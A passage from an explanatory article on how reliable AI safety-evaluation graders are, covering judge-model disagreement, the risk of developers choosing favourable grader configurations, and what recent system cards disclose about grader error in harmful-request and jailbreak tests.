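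The samples are small, which is a reason not to rely on the exact shares. The panel had only three judge models. The 141 items come from 36 prompts, so they are not all independent tests of the benchmark, and about eight borderline items caused most of the disagreement. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work, although the results are unfavorable to its benchmark.

The framework also leaves out the interaction between judge models and the systems they grade, so it can't detect whether a judge model favours one system. It is therefore better suited to a claim about one system's failure rate than to a comparison between systems.

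Messing also compared judge models with people on another task, deciding which country each of 50 responses about political institutions favoured. Single combinations of judge model, wording and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judge models and temperatures raised agreement to 80% and outperformed 73% of the single combinations. The gain is worthwhile, but a fifth of the averaged verdicts still differed from the human majority.

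Variation between graders also lets developers choose a favourable result. Messing calculates the expected advantage by multiplying the standard deviation among configurations by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per configuration, which is about 1.54 for ten configurations. If the standard deviation is the full 1.1 points allowed, a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the lowest failure rate would understate the rate by about 1.7 points on average. A system that fails 4.7% of the time could then appear to fail 3% of the time.

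### What safety reports disclose about their graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% (±0.73 points) without a system prompt and 99.53% (±0.08 points) on the Claude.ai website.

The section on these tests gives neither the grader's sensitivity nor its false-alarm rate, and it doesn't explain which sources of variation the margins include. The first result means that the grader flagged 5.33% of responses. The true failure rate behind that figure depends heavily on the missing information:

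| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 3.8% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 8.9% |

The error rates in the table are invented, but they are not extreme, and the resulting range is much wider than the published margin.

Anthropic discloses the direction of its grader's bias, describing the grading as "deliberately conservative". It says that many flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one, the model refused to name a dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Whether that response is a failure or a false alarm depends on the policy.

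Grader error also affects the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. Most of the 1.67-point gap came from requests about illegal substances. If some of the flagged detail was acceptable harm-reduction advice, and Fable 5.1 gives such advice more often, then the grader has a higher false-alarm rate on Fable 5.1 and part of the gap is not real. Expert labels on a few hundred responses from each model, including unflagged ones, would help settle the question.

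OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because graders, policies and datasets change over time. It gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get around a model's refusals. An update to the card adds that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

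In another of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. This requires a grader with a very low false-alarm rate. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, a model that never gave unsafe help would still fail 64% of tests with 50 attempts.

According to Messing, OpenAI calculates the confidence intervals in its system cards by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that this can make them too narrow. These intervals omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems and the choice of judge model.

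In April 2026, RAND reported average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automatic graders, on a normalized scale. Its best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. An average error tells readers roughly how far to trust a single score, but it combines scores that are too high with scores that are too low. To correct a failure rate, readers need the number of labelled failures and labelled acceptable cases, how many of each the grader flagged, and how the evaluator chose the cases.
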